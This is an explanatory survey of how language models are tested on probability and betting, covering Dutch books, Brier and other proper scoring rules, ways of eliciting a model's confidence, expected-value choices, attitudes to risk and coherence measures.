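# How well language models reason about probabilities and bets

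## What a bet shows about a belief

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which words come next. People now ask these models questions whose honest answer is a probability, such as whether a patient has a disease, a bill will pass or a company will miss its targets. Researchers who study how well the models answer have borrowed many of their tools from betting theory. A bet turns a vague feeling of confidence into a price, and anyone can add prices, compare them and check them against events. Philosophers and mathematicians developed this theory for human judgments about a century ago.

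### Degree of belief as a price

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, argued that the degree of a belief is the extent to which its holder will act on it, and that the lowest odds a person will accept on a bet are a sound way to measure that. He rejected measuring a belief by the strength of the feeling that goes with it, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted, such as that their bread is safe to eat. *The subjective theory*, a chapter by the philosopher Donald Gillies, retells this reasoning. Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926, but it came out only in 1931, after his death. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti arrived at the same central idea independently. He published his version from 1930 onwards and developed it at length in *La prévision* (1937).

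The modern definition of degree of belief uses a contract that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. A judge's degree of belief in the event is her fair price for the contract, the price at which she would as readily buy it as sell it. If she would either buy or sell a contract on rain tomorrow at 0.3, her degree of belief in rain is 0.3. She has a reason to name her fair price only if she doesn't know which side she will get, since a buyer would gain from a low price and a seller from a high one. De Finetti had his students price the results of Italian football matches this way. He let the porter join in, and the porter, who knew more about football, nearly always did best.

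Bookmakers quote odds instead of prices, but odds are easy to convert to probabilities. Decimal odds are the total that a winning stake of 1 brings back, and the matching probability is 1 divided by the odds, so 4.00 corresponds to 0.25. The older form "3 to 1 against" describes the same bet, which wins three for every one risked and so converts to 1/(3 + 1). Probabilities calculated this way are slightly too high because the bookmaker takes a margin. On an evenly matched two-way contest, a bookmaker might offer 1.90 on each side, which converts to 0.526. The two sides add up to 1.053, and the surplus of about 5.3% is the margin. Dividing each side's probability by the total brings it back to 0.5. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a test in which AI agents bet their way through a season of English football, reports a margin of about that size in the odds it used.

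Whether a bet is worth taking depends on its expected gain, which is the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. If a contract costs 0.45 and pays 1 when a fair coin lands heads, the buyer gains 0.55 on heads and loses 0.45 on tails, so her expected gain is 0.5 × 0.55 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.05. At a price of 0.50 the expected gain is zero, so that price is fair. For any contract that pays 1 if an event happens, the expected gain equals the event's probability minus the price. The standard rule for how many contracts to buy is the Kelly stake, the fraction of one's money to bet so that it grows fastest in the long run.

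Bets are an imperfect measure of belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists the ways they can go wrong. The price a judge accepts reflects how much she values money as well as what she believes. De Finetti suggested keeping the stakes small, but, as Ramsey pointed out, people cannot be bothered with trifles. A judge may also bluff, or she may have no single fair price and be willing to buy only below 0.3 and sell only above 0.5. Placing a bet can also affect the outcome, as when someone stakes a fortune on sleeping well tonight. One solution is to use the price the judge regards as fair, whether or not she ever trades at it. This version suits language models well because they have no money to lose and the money in a researcher's prompt is usually imaginary.

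### Prices that guarantee a loss

Suppose that exactly one of two outcomes, A and B, will happen, and that a judge gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5. She should then be willing to pay 0.6 for a contract that pays 1 if A happens, and 0.5 for one that pays 1 if B happens. If she buys both, she pays 1.1 and receives 1, so she loses 0.1 whichever outcome occurs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses these numbers to introduce the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the judge's own probabilities but together lose her money whatever happens. If her probabilities were 0.4 and 0.5 instead, an opponent could buy both contracts from her for 0.9 and collect 1. She can rule out both kinds of loss only if her probabilities add up to exactly 1.

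If a judge's prices break any rule of probability, some set of bets, called a Dutch book, guarantees her a loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against prices that obey the rules. Such prices are called coherent. When many events are linked, a guaranteed loss is harder to spot, so researchers find the largest one with a linear program, a standard optimisation method.

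It is less obvious why this should worry a judge who never meets a cunning bookmaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* raises several objections. An incoherent judge can refuse to bet, or her opponent might take the opposite side of the bets and give her a sure gain. Coherence is also sometimes too strict a standard. A person unsure of a difficult mathematical claim exposes herself to a sure loss with any price other than 0 or 1, yet 0.5 may be a reasonable response to what she knows. The threat of a sure loss is therefore not enough by itself to show that beliefs should be coherent. Ramsey gave a stronger reason when he wrote that an incoherent person's choice would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". The judge in the example values A at 0.6 when asked about A, but when asked about B she says 0.5, which implies 0.5 for A as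 well. Her price for A depends on how the question is worded. This is the more useful way to read a Dutch book for language models, whose output is known to change with the wording of a prompt.

### Scoring a probability against what happened

Coherent prices can still be bad prices, and to find out one has to wait for the event. Meteorologists met the problem early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that a forecaster often finds it easier to study the scoring system than the weather, and so ends up announcing something other than what he thinks. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that left nothing to play for. His answer, in the form now usual for yes-or-no questions, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, averaged over all the questions.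 Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. (Brier added up the squares for both "rain" and "no rain", so his own figures are twice as large.)

To see why it removes the incentive to exaggerate, take a judge who believes 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she expects a loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she tries to look more decisive and reports 0.9, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general a judge who believes *p* and reports *q* expects to lose

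*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so nothing she reports can change it. The second is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper when an honest report earns the best expected score, and strictly proper when no other report ties with it. The Brier score is strictly proper, but many natural-looking rules are not proper at all. Cosma Shalizi's teaching notes on statistics, *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), give the absolute difference between forecast and outcome as an example. Under that rule, a judge who believes 0.7 expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 by reporting 1, so she expects a better score if she claims to be certain.

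A proper score is equivalent to a bet. Suppose a price is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the judge buys a contract that pays 1 if the event happens whenever the price is below the probability she reported. If she reports 0.9 but believes 0.7, she will sometimes buy at prices like 0.8 and expect to lose money. Averaged over all possible prices, her expected loss from misreporting is (*q* − *p*)²/2, where *q* is the probability she reports and *p* is the one she believes. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use the general form of this equivalence to compare the probabilities that models report with the ones their decisions imply.

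Coherence, calibration and accuracy are easily confused. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match frequencies, so events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Accuracy is how close the stated probabilities are to what happened, which the Brier score measures. As an example, three judges each price a contract on rain and another on a dry day for each of ten days, five of which are wet.

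Ann says 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for dry every day. Her prices always add up to 1, so she is coherent, but it rains on only half the days, and her Brier score is a poor 0.41. Ben says 0.5 for rain every day. For dry, he says 0.6 on five days, three of which are dry, and 0.4 on the other five, two of which are dry. Each number he uses matches how often the outcome happens, so he is calibrated. But his two prices add up to 1.1 or 0.9 each day, so anyone could make a Dutch book against him. His Brier score is 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 he would get by answering 0.5 to everything. Cara gives 0.9 to whatever is going to happen and 0.2 to whatever is not. Her prices add up to 1.1, so she is not coherent, and the outcomes she gives 0.9 always happen, so she is not calibrated either. Yet her Brier score is 0.025, the best of the three.

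Ben and Cara illustrate an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* trace to the philosopher James Joyce. One set of probabilities can be better calibrated than another, even if the other gives a higher probability to every truth and a lower one to every falsehood. Brier's real forecasts provide a milder example. It rained on three of his ten occasions, so a forecaster who said "30%" every time would have been coherent and perfectly calibrated, but would have scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 because they generally gave rain a higher probability on the wet occasions than on the dry ones.

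### What a language model does with a question

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next or of filling a blank. The probability of a longer string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) uses this framework for both encoder and decoder models. Encoder models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which is tiny by present standards, read a whole passage and fill a gap in it or score answers that a researcher supplies, but they do not write replies. Decoder models, the family behind today's chatbots, repeatedly pick a token and add it to the text, so they can write at any length and can, for example, explain why a bet is bad.

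Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model's internal numbers for a particular job by training it further on a smaller set of examples. A researcher who wants BERT to choose between two gambles will typically fine-tune it on examples of such choices first, but can ask a chatbot in plain English. Reasoning mode is a setting in which a model writes out intermediate steps, such as the arithmetic of a bet, before it answers. Many current models let the user choose how much reasoning to allow, so the same model can give quite different results. Sun and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-5.5 both with no reasoning and with a medium amount.

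### Three ways to get a probability out of a model

Elicitation is the procedure by which a researcher draws a probability from a model, and there are three main kinds.

One way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to read the probabilities it assigns to words. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes how to do this in a multiple-choice test. The researcher takes the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the position where the answer letter belongs and rescales them to add up to 1. If A has 0.40 and the other letters share 0.20, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, A's rescaled probability is about 0.67. A researcher without access to these numbers can ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer.

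Another way to find out how strongly a model believes something is to ask it for a probability, called a stated probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses a typical prompt, which asks for the model's best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Much of the method's appeal is that every chatbot will supply such a number.

The remaining method, Ramsey's, is to offer the model bets or decisions at different prices and see where its choice changes. A model that buys a contract at 0.6 and declines it at 0.7 reveals a probability between the two. Sun and colleagues gave each model nine such decisions for every problem, separately from asking it for a number. They infer a probability only where the choices have a single switching point, since a model that declines at 0.5 and buys at 0.6 has not revealed any one probability.

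These numbers often differ for one model and one question, partly because they measure different things. A token probability applies to a string of words, while a degree of belief applies to the claim the words express. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are the same answer, but the model divides probability among them. Asher and Bhar conclude that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation need not add up to 1, because other strings also receive some probability.

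The token probability of an answer also depends heavily on the text before it. Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They held each answer and its stated probability fixed, and changed only the context in which they read the token probability. The answers had an average token score of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 inside the prompt that had produced them. This is probably because models tend to answer a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a short answer an unlikely way to begin. Changing the context reversed which measure was better calibrated, the stated probability or the token probability, in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Reasoning mode should also affect the token probability, since a model that has just written "so the answer must be B" will give the letter B a probability close to 1, however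 weak the steps before it.

A model states its confidence as text, and next-word prediction doesn't force that number to match the model's token probabilities. The stated number tends to be too high. In an audit of five models, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found average stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above the share of answers that were right. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that the results also depend on language. On one set of exam questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy in African languages was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two gaps were about equal. Mark Steyvers and Megan Peters, in a review cited by *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), also judge stated confidence less reliable than token probability.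 That ranking is tentative, because Kim and Kang's experiment suggests that a different choice of context can reverse it. The overconfidence is harder to dismiss, since the audit also compared stated confidence with the share of right answers.

To choose between bets, a model has to turn a probability into an action, and it can make mistakes in that step. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the best decision, it chose reliably with medium reasoning, but without reasoning it chose the right action slightly less than nine times in ten. A revealed probability inferred from those choices would be wrong even though the prompt contained the correct one. In principle, a model's decision can also be better than its stated probability would justify, if it forms one estimate when asked for a number and another when asked to act. Sun and colleagues therefore treat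 the stated probability as something observable, not as the model's "true" belief, and measure how much the decisions lose by departing from it.

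## Choosing the gamble with the higher expected gain

The simplest betting test gives a model the probabilities, such as those of a fair coin, so the model only has to work out which option has the higher expected gain and choose it. In 2022, small models could do this only after training on almost identical bets. Models that write out their reasoning now do it well on simple gambles. When they still choose an option with a lower expected gain, the choice is harder to judge, because some of these choices are mistakes and others show caution that a sensible person might share.

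### The first test, on small models

In *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?*, Tang and Kejriwal (2022) ran what they believed to be the first study of this kind. They tested four encoder models, which score answers instead of writing them. BERT is the oldest. RoBERTa has the same structure as BERT but was trained for longer, DeBERTa represents a word's content and position separately, and BigBird can read texts up to eight times as long as BERT can.

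None of these models can answer multiple-choice questions without further training, so Tang and Kejriwal first fine-tuned each one on SWAG, a set of about 73,500 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They called the fine-tuned versions the "default" models. To answer a question, a model reads the question together with one answer at a time and gives each pair a score between 0 and 1.

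Tang and Kejriwal turn these scores into answers in two ways. Their standard method takes the highest-scoring choice as the model's answer. Their threshold method takes every choice that scores above a cut-off, which they tuned on a separate set of questions. A threshold answer can be empty, or it can contradict itself by including both "bet on heads" and "do not bet". The threshold method therefore tests whether a model rejects the bad options as well as whether it ranks the best one first.

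The prizes were objects because models at the time handled numbers badly. The test used five valuable objects (a car, a house, a diamond, an aeroplane and a computer) and five cheap ones (a pen, paper, water, a slipper and a sock). The training questions used different objects, such as a guitar and a cookie.

Tang and Kejriwal first tested whether models could identify which of two objects, such as a car and a pen, is worth more, because a model that cannot do this has no basis for betting on either. These value questions also offered "the same" as an answer and came in four wordings, with 25 test questions each. The default models did no better than chance in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and wording. BigBird got all 25 questions wrong in one wording. Random guessing would have got about eight right, so BigBird must have been consistently biased toward wrong answers. After fine-tuning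 on value questions about the training objects, every model scored between 92 and 100%.

Tang and Kejriwal concluded that the models probably knew the values already and had only needed to learn the format. In the journal version, Tang and Kejriwal (2023) also tested a much cruder system based on FastText, which averages word vectors and ignores word order. Its results are a reason for caution about that conclusion. It scored 100% on two of the four wordings, probably because the correct answer repeated the name of the valuable object. It scored about 30% on the other two, where that shortcut was missing. The larger models did well on all four, so the shortcut cannot explain all of their success.

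### A stake that the question leaves out

In a typical question from the study, a bettor wins a computer if a coin comes up heads and loses a slipper if it comes up tails. The model must choose whether betting on heads, betting on tails or not betting would maximise the bettor's expected gains. The dice version uses even and odd numbers, and the card version uses red and black. Each pair of objects makes four bets of each kind, because either object can be the prize and either outcome can be the winning one. The 25 pairs of test objects therefore make 100 bets of each kind.

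The answer key is based on the assumption that anyone who bets also puts down a stake, but the question includes no stake. If the valuable object is worth *H* and the cheap one *L*, the stake *X* is between *L* and (*H* − *L*)/2. For example, if the computer is worth 100 and the slipper 10, the stake can be 20, because the allowed range is 10 to 45.

According to the main text of the paper, the coin's result applies to everyone who has bet, whichever side they chose. The choice of side affects only whether they get their stake back. A person who bets on heads gains 100 if the coin lands heads, and loses the slipper (10) and the stake (20) if it lands tails, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 30 = 35. A person who bets on tails gains 100 − 20 = 80 on heads and loses 10 on tails, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 10 = 35. The two bets are equally good whatever the values, since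 both formulas come to 0.5(*H* − *L* − *X*).

The formulas in the paper's appendix follow a different rule, under which a person wins or loses an object only if they bet on the side of the coin assigned to it. The expected gain is then 0.5(*H* − *X*) = 40 for betting on heads and 0.5(−*L* − *X*) = −15 for betting on tails. The table gives the expected gains under both rules for this bet and for the reversed bet, in which heads wins the slipper and tails loses the computer.

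| Choice | Win computer or lose slipper: main text | Same bet: appendix | Win slipper or lose computer: main text | Same bet: appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 35 | 40 | −55 | −5 |
| Bet on tails | 35 | −15 | −55 | −60 |
| Do not bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The text and the formulas therefore disagree, and the answer key follows the formulas. This makes no difference for the half of the bets in which the prize is the cheap object, because refusing is best under both rules. For the other half, the key counts only the side with the valuable prize as correct, although the main text's rule makes both sides equally good. A perfect reasoner who followed the main text and chose between tied options at random would score about 75%.

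The hidden stake is another problem. Under the appendix's rule, someone who could bet on the slipper for free should do so, because her expected gain would be 0.5 × 10 = 5. Refusing is correct only because the hidden stake is larger than the prize. The models didn't see the stake or either payoff rule, so part of what they learned in training must have been the conventions of the test.

### How the small models did

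Without any training on bets, the default models chose correctly 25 to 50% of the time. The versions that had learned to answer value questions scored 25 to 52%, with no consistent improvement. Tang and Kejriwal found that several of these scores were significantly better than the 33% expected from random guessing.

That comparison is too generous because "do not bet" is the right answer for half of the bets. A model that always gives that answer scores 50%, and one that always backs heads scores 25%. The FastText system in the 2023 version answered "do not bet" every time, even after training on bets, so it scored exactly 50% in every test. By this standard, the untrained models showed almost no sign of weighing up a bet. Several scored exactly 25%, the same as a model that always picks one side.

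A model might also bet badly because it assigns odd values to things. If it values a pen above an aeroplane, risking the aeroplane to win the pen is reasonable. Tang and Kejriwal therefore scored each bet against the model's own answers to the value questions instead of their own values, a measure they invented and called belief conditioned accuracy. Scores generally changed little, with DeBERTa's rising from 49 to 53% on coins, although BERT's fell from 42 to 27% on cards. For the models trained on value questions, the two measures were always identical, so odd values cannot explain why those models bet badly.

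The measure is less informative for the default models. Their answers to value questions were mostly no better than guesses and depended on the wording, so they are poor evidence of any beliefs the models might have. Tang and Kejriwal expected the measure to matter more for closer comparisons, such as between a silver ring and a platinum one. They left the measure out of the 2023 version.

Training on bets made a large difference. Tang and Kejriwal trained each model on one kind of bet and tested it on all three, always with new objects. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, averaged over the four models.

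| Trained on | Tested on cards | Tested on coins | Tested on dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 97 | 74 | 78 |
| Coins | 77 | 99 | 64 |
| Dice | 69 | 69 | 93 |

The models averaged 96% on the kind of bet they had trained on but only 72% on other kinds, even though drawing a red card or rolling an even number is exactly as likely as flipping heads. Individual scores varied widely. BigBird still scored 97% when it went from coins to dice, but RoBERTa scored only 42%, less than it would have scored by refusing every bet.

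Many of the scores on unfamiliar bets were close to 75%. RoBERTa, for example, scored between 72 and 75% in five of its six changes of format. A model would score 75% if it had learned when to refuse but otherwise always backed the same side. Tang and Kejriwal found that the models did better on the bets they should refuse, and suspected that the models had learned to recognise these questions. But a perfect reasoner who followed the main text's payoff rule would also score 75% against the answer key, so the score can't be used to distinguish the two.

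The results were worse with the threshold method. When Tang and Kejriwal required the model to select only the best choice, changing the kind of bet reduced accuracy by more than 40% on average. After training on cards, BERT identified almost none of the profitable bets on coins and dice. The models did better when any answer without an expected loss counted as correct, but this standard also counts refusing the bet as correct. The study is good evidence that these four models learned a narrow skill. It provides little evidence about models that can explain a bet in words, which Tang and Kejriwal left for others to test.

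### Models that write out their reasoning

Tang and Kejriwal suggested in 2023 that models might bet better if they worked through a problem in steps, and later studies support this. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2024 experiment by Ryan Liu and others in which models chose between gambles with known probabilities. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they almost always chose the gamble with the highest expected value. When they did not, their choices were noisy and sometimes did not depend on the probabilities at all. The models also predicted that people would choose far more rationally than people do.

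Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared several families of models with and without reasoning mode. They began with four rules that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s:

- Completeness: for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
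- Independence: if each of two options is mixed with the same chance of a third, the preference between them stays the same.

A person whose choices obey all four rules acts as if she gives every outcome a utility, a number for how much it is worth to her, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Models in reasoning mode obeyed the rules more often than the other models did. Tak and colleagues thought the other models broke the rules so often that estimating their preferences made little sense.

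Tak and colleagues then looked closely at Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, in reasoning mode. In one experiment, the model chose between a sure sum and a gamble, such as a guaranteed $5 or a 10% chance of $100. They varied the sums, the probability and the wording, and recorded how often the model gambled at each difference in expected value between the two options. The model switched abruptly from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's expected value became higher. It also weighted probabilities nearly as stated, whereas people often give too much weight to small chances.

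Some larger models follow expected value less closely. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how nine models chose between gambles and sure sums. Most of the choices tracked expected value, but the models differed clearly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 83.5% of the gambles with a higher expected value than the sure sum and 10.8% of those with a lower one. Llama 3.1 70B took 73.0% and 21.2%. Llama 4 Maverick turned down most gambles of both kinds, taking 31.9% and 22.8%. GPT-4o mini took 53.6% of the gambles with a lower expected value than the sure sum.

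A model can also calculate correctly in its written reasoning and then fail to use the result. Tak and colleagues print the reasoning of a larger version of Qwen3 on a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. The model correctly works out that $100 would grow to only about $100.05 overnight at a realistic interest rate, which makes $105 tomorrow the better option. It then discusses at length the fact that the question gives no interest rate, and answers that it is indifferent.

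### Mistakes and attitudes to risk

A person who takes $5 instead of a 10% chance of $100 gives up $5 of expected value, but she may not be making a mistake. For many people, a second $50 is worth less than the first. Suppose the utility she gets from a sum of money is its square root. The sure $5 then has a utility of about 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 = 1. She should refuse the gamble until the chance of winning reaches about 22%, whereas someone who cares only about expected value would switch at 5%. Economists call the first person risk-averse and the second risk-neutral. Neither attitude is irrational, but a person who refuses the gamble because she thinks 10% of $100 is $1 has made a mistake.

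One refusal cannot separate these cases, but a long series of choices can. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) uses a standard model of choice in which the probability of taking the gamble is

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*U*₁ − *U*₂))),

where *U*₁ is the expected utility of the gamble and *U*₂ is that of the sure sum. The shape of the utility function describes the attitude to risk. If it flattens out as the sums grow, the chooser is risk-averse, and if it steepens, she seeks risk. The number *β* describes how reliably she picks the option that she herself values more. In the square-root example the gamble is worse by 1.24. With a *β* of 5 she takes it about 0.2% of the time. With a *β* of 0.2 she takes it 44% of the time, so her choices are nearly random even though her attitude to risk is the same.

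Attitude to risk and reliability of choice vary separately in language models. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fits a similar model to choices in a gambling task with coloured boxes. GPT and Gemini avoided risk more than the human players did, while Claude, DeepSeek and a second OpenAI model sought it. DeepSeek and the second OpenAI model chose very consistently, but Claude's choices varied more. Gemini also favoured the red boxes and DeepSeek disfavoured them, which no attitude to risk can justify. All the language models distorted the probabilities more than people did. This conflicts with the finding that Qwen3-4B barely distorted probabilities, though the two studies used different tasks and formulas.

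Whether a cautious choice counts as a mistake also depends on how the question is worded. Tang and Kejriwal asked what would maximise expected gains, so caution could not justify a wrong answer. It could if the question only asked which option to take. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, eight of the nine models gambled only 10.8 to 38.1% of the time when the gamble and the sure sum had equal expected value, a mild risk aversion that did not lower their expected gains.

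Many people also weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. This loss aversion is central to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose. Researchers measure its strength with a number, *λ*. A person with a *λ* of 2 accepts a coin toss that could cost her $10 only if she could win at least $20. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Tak and colleagues estimated *λ* at 0.88 to 1.59 across the nine models and found little loss aversion in Qwen3-4B. Prospect theory still gave the best fit for eight of the nine models, partly because it can account for their preference for the sure sum.

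Qwen3-4B did strongly prefer known probabilities to unknown ones when Tak and colleagues offered it two bets with the same prize, one with a 50% chance of winning and the other with an unknown mix of winning and losing outcomes. People often do the same, which is hard to reconcile with assigning each outcome a single probability. Suppose a box holds only red and black balls, in unknown proportions. Someone who would rather bet on a fair coin than on red seems to give red a probability below 0.5. If she would also rather bet on the coin than on black, she seems to give black a probability below 0.5 too, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. Still, caution may be sensible when the odds are unknown.

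### How easily the attitude changes

A sentence in the prompt can change a model's attitude to risk. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as if it were afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When they told it to act angry, it took more gambles, including some with an expected loss. In their illustration, a model correctly calculates that the gamble has the higher expected value, but refuses it because the user wants it to show fear.

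They also tried leaving the prompt alone and adding a pattern associated with an emotion to the model's internal numbers. The effects were smaller and less reliable but more like those in people. A model given the fear pattern became more cautious, but it still gambled more when the gamble was better. The attitude to risk measured in a test depends on the model's instructions as well as the model itself, so a company that gives its assistant an anxious or daring personality may change the assistant's financial advice.

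Qwen3-4B also priced the same object differently depending on whether it was buying or selling. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, but the model's average selling price was below its average buying price. This is worse than the human habit, because anyone could buy an object from the model at its selling price, sell it back at its buying price and keep the difference. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to ask for less. The prices came from questions about what the model would pay or accept, and no trade took place.

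A model's choices between lotteries may also predict little about its other decisions. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) compares how models score on a set of lotteries with how they respond to written dilemmas, using three prompts and three levels of reasoning. The lottery scores predicted responses to the dilemmas in almost none of these conditions. With more reasoning, the relationship seemed to become slightly negative, but it was mostly indistinguishable from zero. A company that wants to know how cautious a model's medical or business advice will be should therefore test the model on that kind of advice.

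### Testing choices without an answer key

If different attitudes to risk are all acceptable, a single choice between gambles often has no right answer, but a set of choices can still be inconsistent. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes testing models for this inconsistency using representation theorems, which state that a set of choices obeys certain rules if and only if some well-defined goal could explain all of them. The researcher needs only the model's own choices and does not have to decide in advance which goal is right. Applying the same approach to stated probabilities means searching for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that look acceptable under those probabilities but together guarantee a loss.

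For preferences, Andrews uses a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. The researcher gives the model a budget and a list of prices, has it choose what to buy, and repeats this with other prices and budgets. If the model buys one bundle when it could have afforded another, its choice reveals that it likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle was cheaper, the choice reveals a strict preference, since the model could have bought that bundle and had money left for more.

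Suppose a judge has 32 to spend on two contracts, one that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays 1 if it stays dry. The first time, rain contracts cost 0.4 and dry contracts 0.6, and she buys 20 rain and 40 dry. The second time, the prices are reversed, and she buys 40 rain and 20 dry. Each time she spends the whole 32, but the bundle she chose the other time would have cost only 28. She has therefore revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other, and no utility function can explain both choices.

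Afriat's theorem also covers longer chains of choices. If no chain leads to a contradiction of this kind, some utility function explains all the choices. Researchers often use Afriat's efficiency index to measure how serious a violation is. They shrink the budgets used in the comparisons by a common factor until the contradictions disappear. In the example this happens at 28/32, so the index is 0.875. An index of 1 means the choices are consistent, apart from some special cases with exact ties, which random prices avoid.

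Language models have done well on this test. Andrews reports that Yiting Chen and others gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas, including risky investments and food. Its average indexes were above 0.997, higher than those of people in similar experiments. But each task had only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself. Another study he cites found that models became much less consistent when the prompt gave them a specialist role, such as a biotechnology expert. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed during a test but describing the same problem in several ways, and counting it as a failure if the model's choices contradict each other across descriptions.

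Afriat's test does not check whether the choices fit a stable belief about the weather. Suppose another judge has 34 to spend when rain contracts cost 0.6 and dry contracts 0.4, and she buys 50 rain and 10 dry. On a second occasion she has 25 to spend, both kinds cost 0.5, and she buys 20 rain and 30 dry. She passes the test because her first bundle would have cost 30 on the second occasion, more than she had. But she bought more rain contracts and fewer dry ones when rain was relatively expensive. If each extra contract of a kind is worth no more to her than the one before, this makes sense only if she thought rain more likely on the first occasion.

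Federico Echenique and Kota Saito devised a test that a set of choices passes if and only if a chooser who does not seek risk could have made all of them using one fixed set of probabilities and one utility function. The test therefore checks beliefs and preferences together. Andrews found no published study that had applied such a test to language models, and he proposes a score for how far a model's choices fall short. A strong dislike of unknown probabilities, like Qwen3-4B's, can make a model fail. Andrews notes that some people might want this caution in an AI system, and that weaker rules allow for it. Under one such rule, the chooser considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by the worst case in that range.

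A model can pass any of these tests and still judge probabilities very badly. A model that always spends half its budget on rain contracts and half on dry ones would pass both Afriat's test and Echenique and Saito's, whatever the prices, because its choices fit a probability of 0.5 for rain and a utility function that grows with the logarithm of the payout. It would pass even if the contracts were for rain in the Sahara, where a probability of 0.5 is far too high.

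## Whether stated probabilities fit together

Asking a model to state its probabilities tests whether they are coherent more directly than inferring them from its choices between bets. Language models often break the rules of probability when they answer each question in a separate conversation. The better models do so far less when the questions share a conversation, which raises the question of whether a model has settled beliefs.

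### From a theorem to a measurement

Suppose a judge has stated probabilities for a finite list of events. De Finetti proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against her if and only if some assignment of probabilities to every combination of the events agrees with all her numbers. As Andrews points out, if a search for a Dutch book shows that none exists, her answers cannot fail any other test of coherence, so a researcher does not have to check the rules of probability one at a time.

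The theorem only separates coherent answers from incoherent ones. To measure how incoherent they are, a researcher calculates how much an opponent could be sure of winning. She first lists the atoms, which are the most detailed outcomes that the events distinguish. Questions about rain in Boston and rain in New York give four atoms: rain in both cities, only in Boston, only in New York, or in neither. Let *p*ᵢ be the stated probability of event *i*, and let *b*ᵢ be the number of contracts the opponent buys on it, with a negative number if she sells. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in atom *j* and 0 if it does not. The arbitrage profit is then

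max over *b* of min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ), where Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

The sum is what the opponent gains if atom *j* comes true. She picks the set of bets that maximizes her gain in the worst case. Without a limit on the total stake, she could double her profit by doubling every bet. A linear program solves the problem exactly, and the maximum is zero only if the stated probabilities are coherent.

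The arbitrage profit also equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured as the largest change to any single probability. For example, the judge gave 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. An opponent who sells her half a contract on each receives 0.55 and pays out 0.5, for a sure profit of 0.05. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, each 0.05 below what she stated.

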